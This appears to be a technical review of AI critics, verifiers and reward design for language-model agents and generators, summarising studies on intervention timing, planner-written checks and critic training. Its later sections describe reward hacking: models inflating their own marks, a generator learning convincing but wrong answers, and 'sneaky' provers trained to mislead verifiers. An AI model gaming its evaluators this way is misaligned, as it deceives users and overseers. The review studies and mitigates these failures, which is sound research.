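The end critic raised the average in all three groups with gpt-oss-120b, but with Qwen3 it helped weak answers and harmed strong ones. Some of the Qwen3 pattern would probably appear without any critic, because answers that scored well partly by luck tend to score lower on a second attempt, and unlucky ones tend to score higher. This effect can't explain why every group improved with gpt-oss-120b, although the top group has only four questions.

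Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that early feedback can disrupt the agent's reasoning. The plan critic also had to comment before anyone had looked at the data. Plan review did better in *From Intent to Execution* (2026), where a critic checked five features of a plan, such as whether the dependencies between its steps were valid. The critic kept the parts that passed and asked for changes only to the rest. Several measures of plan quality improved, but they don't measure the quality of the final work. Anthropic has moved from checking after each block of programming work to checking at the end.

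### A critic that interrupts

A critic that checks only at the end can act too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only at about step 16. A critic that waits for visible failure would usually step in after the run could no longer be recovered.

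Interrupting early can also be risky, even when the critic seems accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

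When the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place and told the agent that it might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with the critic's raw risk scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, which makes four versions. The table compares success without the critic and with the best of the four:

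| Agent's model | HotPotQA (100 questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) | ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered MiniMax's score by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed on its own. Even that result (p = 0.014) is borderline, given that there were four versions.

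Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that succeed when the critic intervenes, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that then fail. They correspond to the overall repair and damage rates in the accounting identity, so intervention helps only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

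An agent that usually succeeds has few runs to recover and many to disrupt.

All the disruptions came from runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, Qwen immediately identified the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so the agent started a search. The critic interrupted that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

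The AUROC of 0.94 comes from only 21 test tasks, and it measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without help, but 78 runs reached the maximum of three interventions, so at least 36 of the questions Qwen could answer by itself drew three interventions each.

A critic's accuracy and the agent's ability to cope with being corrected both seem to matter, based on estimates by Vasudev and colleagues, although they conclude that accuracy matters less. If the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, MiniMax would have gained 4 points on HotPotQA instead of losing 26, so the false alarms did a lot of harm. But even with perfect predictions, none of the three models would have gained more than 8 points, because the agents often failed to recover.

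Replacing the standard warning with a specific one written by the agent's own model did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Another option is to let the agent finish two runs and have the critic choose the better one. Always choosing correctly would have added 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA, since this method doesn't disturb a run in progress. But when the two runs disagreed, the critic picked the correct one in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

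### Testing the critic on 50 tasks first

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small pilot before switching on a critic that can interrupt. With their figures for Qwen on ALFWorld, it works like this:

1. Run the agent without the critic on 50 typical tasks. About 89% of runs failed.
2. Run the same tasks with the critic, and pair each result with the earlier one.
3. Find the share of earlier failures that now succeed. The recovery rate was about 12%.
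4. Find the share of earlier successes that now fail. The disruption rate was about 56%.
5. Calculate the break-even failure rate, which is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Use the critic only if the agent's failure rate is safely above this. Here, 89% was above 82%, so the test favoured the critic.

The accounting identity gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 points. This matches the gain the pilot measured with rollbacks, as it must for any batch of counted outcomes. For the pilot's own tasks, the test is therefore equivalent to checking whether the score went up. The two rates are more useful for estimating what would happen if the agent improved or the tasks got harder, provided the rates stay the same.

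Across all 202 tasks, Qwen gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the version. A pilot of 50 tasks should reveal a loss of 26 points, but it is too small to confirm a gain of two or three. Only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without the critic, so the disruption rate is very uncertain. Agents also give different results when they repeat a task, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions would occur even without a critic. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how many.

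Vasudev and colleagues also advise against intervening in the first two steps. Allowing interventions only after step 5 did slightly better on HotPotQA than the usual rollback (53% against 51%). On ALFWorld, this stricter rule removed the critic's benefit. Qwen scored 5.8% without a critic, 5.8% with late warnings and 4.3% with late rollbacks. Early interventions therefore seem to have caused the harm on HotPotQA and the gain on ALFWorld.

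### Choosing the moment

Having the critic comment on a fixed schedule is a simple way to limit interruptions, but the comments may come at the wrong time. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe a programming agent whose critic commented every five steps. The agent had just opened the code containing a bug when the critic told it to keep searching. By the time the critic suggested a fix, the agent had decided to stop.

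An alternative, LivePlan, monitors the run with ordinary rules instead of a language model. The rules check for signs of trouble, such as submitting an untested fix, repeating the same action or spending seven steps in the same phase of work. The system consults an adviser model, which suggests the next step, only when a rule detects one of these signs. If the problem is serious, LivePlan also blocks the agent's next action.

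Liu and colleagues compared four methods on about 265 software problems with three different agents. Wherever a method used an adviser, it was the same model, and a stronger one than the agent. The counts below add up the three agents and compare each method with a plain run:

| Method | When advice comes | Failures rescued | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | After a full run, as a new plan for a second run | 63 | 60 |
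| Periodic adviser | Every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| Rules with standard messages | When a rule detects trouble | 68 | 44 |
| LivePlan | When a rule detects trouble | 92 | 11 |

LivePlan rescued about as many runs as the periodic adviser but turned far fewer successes into failures. The rules alone don't explain this, since the same rules with standard messages lost 44 successes. The improvement seems to come from combining a selective trigger with specific advice.

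SAGE, which replaces the whole plan, did worst. In one case, its new plan led the agent to spend its first ten steps looking for a file that did not exist. SAGE changed 123 outcomes across the three agents, but repeating the plain run changed roughly 125 (12% to 20% of tasks), so SAGE may have achieved little more than a second attempt would have. LivePlan raised success by 5.5 to 15.2 points on all tasks, and still raised it by 3.4 to 9.9 points on tasks with the same result in both plain runs.

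Zhao and colleagues check every action just before it takes effect. Their "sentinel", a model with 1.7 billion parameters, can allow the action, withhold it and suggest a correction, or pause the run to ask a person for information. During training, a larger teacher model judged each recorded action knowing what happened next, and the sentinel learned to match those judgements without that knowledge.

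On 50 software tasks, the sentinel raised the success rate of an agent running on Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 44%. It fixed eight runs that had failed without it and broke one that had succeeded. A periodic critic of the same size fixed one and broke six. Zhao and colleagues found missed errors more harmful than false alarms. Without the teacher, the sentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and the agent solved only 34% of tasks.

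On HotPotQA, false alarms caused most of the harm. The programming agent's results probably differed partly because it failed 70% of the time on its own, which left more failures to fix and fewer successes to disrupt. It also received a specific suggestion, which is easier to assess and reject than a bare warning. The result is still fragile. When the researchers reused stored calculations to save computing time, small numerical differences changed a few of the sentinel's decisions, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18.

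People also find it hard to judge when to intervene. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked where to intervene in a run of 56 actions. One at first flagged 53 and had to start again with clearer instructions. The agent can instead choose when it is reviewed. In one version of the system in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an agent can request a review whenever it is unsure, and the critic may advise but not act.

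### Scoring each step or only the outcome

A step-level verifier scores each step of the work, while outcome-only scoring judges just the result. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome scores are reliable when there is a trustworthy way to check the answer but don't show which steps were useful, and that step scores are more detailed but come from trained models that can be biased.

Step scores and outcome scores can also disagree when both are correct. An agent might search correctly for a flight that turns out to be sold out, so its steps score well but the outcome fails. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the two scores separate. A combined score might give an agent credit for effort when the user got nothing, or penalise it for something outside its control. In a pipeline, the outcome score can determine whether the work is released,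 and the reviser can use the step scores to locate problems.

A critic may need to know what a task requires to judge its steps well. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a critic's explanations of the agents' incorrect actions. The explanations were less useful when the critic had not seen the reference actions and marking criteria.

### How small scoring errors build up, and how backtracking helps

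Step scores can also guide a generator as it writes. At each step, the system multiplies the generator's probability for each candidate continuation by the verifier's score, and favours continuations with a high product. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in the verifier can add up over a long output.

In the first example, a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. Valid strings should contain equal numbers of *a* and *b* on average. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high for any partial string that ends in *a*. The chance of choosing *a* then rises from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A string of 100 letters would have about 52 *a*s instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. A string of 10,000 would have about 5,240 instead of 5,000,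 and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 100. The strings are all still valid, but they are no longer a representative sample of valid strings.

In the second example, the verifier's score comes one step late, and this does affect quality. The score reflects everything except the step being considered, so it doesn't help the generator choose that step, and the generator does no better than it would without a verifier. But the score does show whether the previous step was good, so a system that can go back could use it.

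Rohatgi and colleagues built an algorithm, VGB, that does this. From any partial output, it repeats three steps:

1. With probability ½, stay put. This is a technical device that helps the process settle.
2. Otherwise, give every possible move a weight. The weight for deleting the last step is the verifier's score for the current partial output. The weight for adding a new step is the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result.
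3. Choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.

Suppose again that the verifier scores a step too high. The algorithm is then more likely to add that step, but also more likely, by the same factor, to delete it once it has been added. Over many moves, the two effects cancel.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that finished outputs of any length come as close as desired to the correct distribution if every step score is wrong by no more than a fixed factor and the system can check finished outputs exactly. Without an exact final check, some error remains, but it does not build up with length in the same way.

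VGB takes far more computation than a one-way process, which writes an n-step output in n steps. VGB needs on the order of n³ moves, which a modified version reduces to n². For a 100-step output, the modified version needs roughly 10,000 moves instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

The experiments were small. With a half-billion-parameter language model that wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the desired range of lengths better than the one-way method (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but it was no better at matching the range of data types.

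VGB also needs steps it can undo. Deleting part of a draft is easy, but an agent can't unsend an email. Going back isn't always protective. The rollbacks in *The Intervention Paradox* also undid actions, but a fixed risk threshold triggered them, and no exact check at the end corrected the critic's mistakes.

### Checks written by the planner

A critic that sees only one step may not know what later steps need from it. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, address this by having the planner write the checks. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

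1. A planner breaks the task into subtasks and specifies what each must return.
2. For each subtask, the planner writes checks as Python code, plain-language criteria or both.
3. A cheaper model carries out the subtask, and a verifier applies the checks. The output must pass all of them.
4. If a check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in total.
5. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work restarts. The system stops after five rounds of planning.

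In one VeriMAP example, the problem is to find whether there is a number x that never solves the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The model solved for a, got a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and concluded that both numbers qualify. Only 2 does, because substituting x = 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, while x = −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true. A general critic that saw only the latest step accepted both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the next step and written a Python check for it, which caught the error.

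The table compares VeriMAP with a similar system that uses a general critic, and with a single agent running on the planner's model, GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Planner with general critic | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Hard programming tasks | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School arithmetic | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
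| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP beat the general critic on every benchmark, by about 12 points on the two hardest. Its lead over a single strong agent was much smaller, at four points on hard programming tasks (three of the 74 problems) and 0.4 points on olympiad mathematics.

The planner's checks were stricter than the general critic. On the hard programming tasks, the general critic passed a wrong result in 72% of cases and never rejected a correct one. VeriMAP passed a wrong result in 23% of cases but rejected a correct one in 22%. Since VeriMAP solved about 41% of these tasks, its checks apparently rejected around half of its correct solutions. Yin and colleagues found the same excessive strictness in checking programs written by models. In VeriMAP, a false rejection mostly wastes further attempts, but a gate that withheld every rejected result would lose many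 correct results.

On olympiad mathematics, VeriMAP's checks passed a wrong answer in 55% of cases. The system keeps trying until the checks pass, so most of the errors left at the end are ones the checks missed. The checks may still have caught many other errors along the way.

Results also depend on the planner and the type of task. On questions about news articles, where nearly all the checks were in plain language, VeriMAP scored lower than the general critic with both planners. The scores were 55.8% and 65.8% with OpenAI's o3, and 64.6% and 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude working alone scored 84.4%. A planner that misunderstands the question can write a bad plan and then checks that approve the results.

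## Training critics, and training generators against them

A designer who wants a better critic can rewrite its prompt, move it to another stage or train it. Training usually means reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes several criticisms, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The critic therefore learns to write whatever scores well, which may not be useful criticism.

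The same method can train a generator, with the critic's verdict as the reward. The critic's mistakes then matter more than in a single review, because the generator learns to produce more of the outputs the critic wrongly accepts.

### What to reward a critic for

| What the reward measures | What it requires | How a useless criticism can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with known errors or scores | Work that experts have marked | The score is right but the reported fault is invented |
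| Approval from a human or model judge | Ratings of the criticism itself | The criticism reads well but the reviser can't carry it out |
| Improvement in the revised work | A reviser and a way to score its work | The reviser improves the work without using the criticism |

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a critic for agreeing with experts, who had scored each proof 0, ½ or 1. If the expert score was s and the critic predicted s′, the critic earned 1 − |s′ − s|. A critic that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if none of the flaws it described existed. A critic that ignored the proof and always answered ½ would have earned at least ½ every time.

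Training a model with a reward for approval requires a judge to rate its outputs. OpenAI used contractors' ratings to train CriticGPT, but human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a model instead. A model judge can agree with people less often than a small test suggests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on 15 code repositories matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases on those repositories, but in only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

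Even a fair rating of a criticism may not predict whether the reviser can use it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes two criticisms of the same martial-arts story. A judge rated the one from a 32-billion-parameter critic 9.00 out of 10 for quality, and the one from an 8-billion-parameter critic 8.33. The same 8-billion-parameter model then revised the story using each criticism. It scored 3.50 for following the better-rated criticism and 8.75 for following the other. The smaller critic's suggestions were limited changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger part. The larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, and the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it.

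The researchers picked this case to illustrate the mismatch, and the average effect was much smaller. Across 1,000 writing tasks with the same reviser, the larger critic scored 0.13 points higher for quality, and the reviser followed its advice less closely, by 0.22 points. The revised texts were still 0.09 points better. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter reviser while keeping the same criticism raised adherence by 1.00 points and revision quality by 0.31.

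Rewarding improvement avoids this problem but can give the critic credit for the reviser's own work. When Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had a model revise its drafts without criticism, its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks marked out of 100, still rose by 0.97 points.

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built training data from pairs of criticisms of the same answer. GPT-4 first assessed the individual faults that each criticism reported. For each criticism, four small models then revised the answer eight times apiece. The researchers kept a pair only if the criticism that GPT-4 preferred also led to better revisions on average. Because both criticisms address the same answer, whatever the revisers would have improved anyway should be about the same for both, and averaging 32 revisions removes much of the luck. Training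 on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter critic's score by 6.3 points on one test of criticism but by only 0.51 on another.

### Rewarding a criticism only if the reviser uses it

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues combine the three ideas. Their reward is meant to be high only if a criticism names a real weakness, the reviser follows it, and that aspect of the work improves. One model with 8 billion parameters writes and revises, and another of the same size criticises. A round of training works like this:

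1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The critic writes four criticisms of it.
3. The generator revises the draft four times, once under each criticism.
4. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives the task, draft, criticism and revision together. It scores the validity of the criticism, how far the revision follows it, the improvement in the targeted aspect, and faithfulness to the original task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward.
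5. Training compares each reward with the average of the four. If the rewards are 4, 6, 6 and 8, the last criticism becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect.
6. The updated critic comments on a new set of drafts, and the generator revises them. The judge compares each revision with its draft without seeing the criticism. From the revisions it prefers, the researchers take 2,000 and train the generator to favour the revision over the draft.
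7. The next round starts with the updated generator and critic. There are three rounds in all.

The critic has to keep learning because the generator changes. A later version of the generator may no longer need feedback that helped an earlier one, and it may be able to use feedback that was once too hard to follow.

The judge writes down the four separate scores first, then chooses the overall score without a formula. The rule that a criticism must be real, followed and effective therefore exists only in the judge's instructions.

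The table compares this reward with simpler ones. The middle column shows the gain on WritingBench from one revision. The last column shows the generator's score after training, when it works without a critic.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | 72.33 (untrained) |
| gpt-oss-120b, with no special training | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for rated quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
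| Rewarded for improvement | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Combined reward, one stage | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| Combined reward, three rounds | not reported | 76.72 |

The content of the criticism mattered. A general instruction to improve the text added 1.01 points, about the same as no criticism, and criticism written for a different text added only 0.55. About 1.8 points of the 2.78-point gain therefore came from criticism that fitted the draft.

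The evidence that the combined reward is better than a plain reward for improvement is weaker. The generators differed by only a third of a point after training, and each score comes from one trained model, so another training run might reverse the order. The improvement reward also had only three values (better, equal or worse), so if all four revisions beat the draft, all four criticisms earned the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. Some of the combined reward's advantage may come from its finer ten-point scale.

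On 50 writing tasks, a majority of three human annotators preferred the generator trained over three rounds to the one trained in a single stage by 36 to 5, though both had the same total amount of training data. They also preferred the single-stage generator to the one trained with gpt-oss-120b's criticisms, by 35 to 7. They did not compare the combined reward with the two simpler rewards.

A generator also gained less from a critic trained for a different generator. An 8-billion-parameter generator gained 3.63 points with a critic trained for it, 2.75 with one trained for a smaller model of the same family, and 2.29 with one trained for a small Llama model.

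The reward depends on a judge model's scores, so it could reflect that model's own preferences. To test this, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score 800 revisions. When both judges scored one revision in a pair above the other, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two models could still share a preference that people would reject.

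### A second verifier for invented faults

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, dealt with invented faults by training another model to check the critic's reports. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and scores it. Experts marked a sample of these reports for whether the faults were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the experts' marks. The verifier's reward then became

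format × score accuracy × report quality,

where the format term is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verifier supplies the last term. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported by imaginary faults now earns little or nothing.

The second check improved the reasons the verifier gave, raising the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while its score predictions stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality measurement, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rewards rather than from more honest reports. An independent check by experts would be better evidence.

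The next step was to train a generator against both. When a generator had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the proof and the self-assessment separately:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment.

The verifier supplies the proof score. The highest possible rewards, assuming the right format, are:

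| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| ½ | ½ | 0.62 |
| ½ | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives more reward for reporting that its proof failed than for claiming success, but far more for fixing the proof. It therefore has an incentive to find and repair faults before it finishes. These rewards depend on the verifier's judgment, so a wrong proof that the verifier passes can receive the full reward if the generator also calls it correct.

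As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find and marking new proofs by hand took longer, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof was marked correct. Doubtful cases were sent to experts or discarded.

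In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements. Its weakness is that when the verifier misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct and trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

For the hardest problems, the final system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results depend on both the trained models and a very large search, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

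### Successors in mathematics

At the 2026 olympiad, a system from NVIDIA scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed DeepSeek's reward for the generator but gave the self-assessment no weight. They don't report a comparison with and without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear whether that term helps.

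The researchers compared three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra as critics: the general release, a version fine-tuned on examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. They ran each version eight times on 300 difficult proofs. A jury of three outside models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decided which proofs were correct.

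| Critic | Judgements needed to accept a proof | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Both trained versions were much stricter than the general release. Moshkov and colleagues chose the panel that rejected 81.3% of correct proofs because false rejections do little harm in their system. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where it can still be revised or submitted, while a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong answer.

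The 1.1% may be too low because it counts only errors the jury could detect. At the contest, the system's own critics and the jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, but the official human graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each from the graders. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based verification.

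Other groups have used a reference to check the critic's reasons. When Kong and colleagues trained their own proof critic, the meta-verifier compared each review with the experts' analysis of the proof. Run eight times per proof, as described earlier, that critic did much better overall than GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains proof critics using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. However, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models as graders and found that they still fell short of expert-level agreement.

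### How training can ruin a critic

A critic can get a high reward by always giving the most common verdict. If 90% of training examples are acceptable, a critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time and detects no errors.

*InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a pipeline that makes illustrated step-by-step guides. A planner writes the steps, an image generator draws each one, and a critic compares the picture with the instruction. If the critic finds a mismatch, it rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. The critic's reward combined the correctness of its verdicts with the improvement from its rewritten prompts. When the researchers trained the critic on unfiltered data, it often approved images regardless of their quality.

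The pipeline's average score on a benchmark of such guides was 62.8 with this critic and 66.3 with one trained on filtered data. For the images alone, the scores were 67.3 and 74.0, compared with 61.8 when the pipeline had only one attempt per image, so the weaker critic must still have caught some bad images. The filter both balanced the verdicts and removed examples in which the revisions had failed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from the imbalance.

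A critic that relies on shortcuts is harder to notice than one that approves everything. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of a particular family of models, and a critic to distinguish it from the family's real reasoning. The first critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, it had learned to rely on features that separated the two kinds of text without capturing what made the reasoning realistic. It still did well on unseen examples, so it would have passed an ordinary test, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. This is one author's account of one failed attempt, and it gives no figures. The critic also judged style, not correctness.

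### Better scores without better work

Training a generator against a fixed critic improves the generator's output only while the critic's score tracks quality. After that, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the generator exploits flaws in the score.

Reward hacking can happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. Another session of the same model gave comments and marks each time, and three human readers marked every version using the same criteria. The model's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's marks were also higher than the human marks, but the human marks for its later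 versions improved.

The conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. When GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human marks was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles exploit the same flaws because they share a model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same model's marks weren't inflated when it saw only the essay. Scoring each version in a fresh session looks like an easy precaution for a pipeline that revises work repeatedly.

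Training can produce a much larger gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers.

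| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted by the same model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted by all three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The generator had become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and models not used in the training also accepted its errors. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not become inflated, so the judge's reward had evidently caused the problem.

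The possible size of the gap follows from the same rates as the accounting identity. With accuracy A, detection rate r and false-rejection rate f, the share of accepted answers minus the share of correct ones is

(1 − A)(1 − r) − A f.

Even if the judge accepts everything, the gap cannot exceed 1 − A, where A is the generator's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and the measured gap was 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% before training, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 8.6. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the generator usually fails, where designers are also most likely to want a critic.

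The same pattern appears in writing and other open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators were trained against ordinary model judges. Their scores from those judges kept rising, while their scores from a separate, more trusted judge began to fall.

### Keeping the critic reliable during training

One response is to keep retraining the critic on the generator's latest mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for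 high-scoring but incorrect ones. They trained the next verifier on solutions from both roles.

The verifiers became harder to mislead over several rounds. In one comparison, the researchers trained new provers against fixed verifiers. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget withstood the new provers' attempts to mislead it for 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the budget remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

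The aim was to produce solutions that people could check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. They became slower and less accurate at judging the prover's solutions when it had trained only for correct answers. After training against the verifiers, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as its initial ones, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. Because of the 45-second limit, the result may not apply to people who check carefully.

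The effect of the verifier's size seems to contradict *TraceForge*. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It was unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Their verifier learned from known answers, whereas Wang's critic only had to distinguish two sources of text, so a small critic in Wang's setup may have had more opportunity to succeed by shortcuts. The two results don't support a general rule about how large a critic should be.

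Another response is to stop the proposed answer from influencing the critic. In Zhou's experiment, telling the judge to recalculate the answer didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. With this version as the reward, false acceptance stayed at zero throughout training.

This works only if the critic can solve the problem. A critic that accepts only answers matching its own will pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge got about 7% of them wrong when it solved them itself. The small vision models in *Verification Mirage* usually repeated their original errors, and comparing answers made them worse critics. Zhou's generator was also deliberately weak. If a critic can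 solve 93% of the problems the generator gets wrong, the simplest improvement is to use the critic's answers.

A generator can also learn from the text of a criticism instead of a score. Zeng and colleagues had a model assess every action an agent took in online shopping and customer-service tasks. For each wrong action, the model wrote an explanation and a corrected action, and the agent then trained to reproduce both. Across eight combinations of agent and task, this training gave an average success rate 8.4 percentage points higher than training on corrected actions alone. One combination gained 27 points, and the other seven gained an average of 5.6. Training on explanations alone also did better than training on corrections alone when the training examples for both included the mistake.

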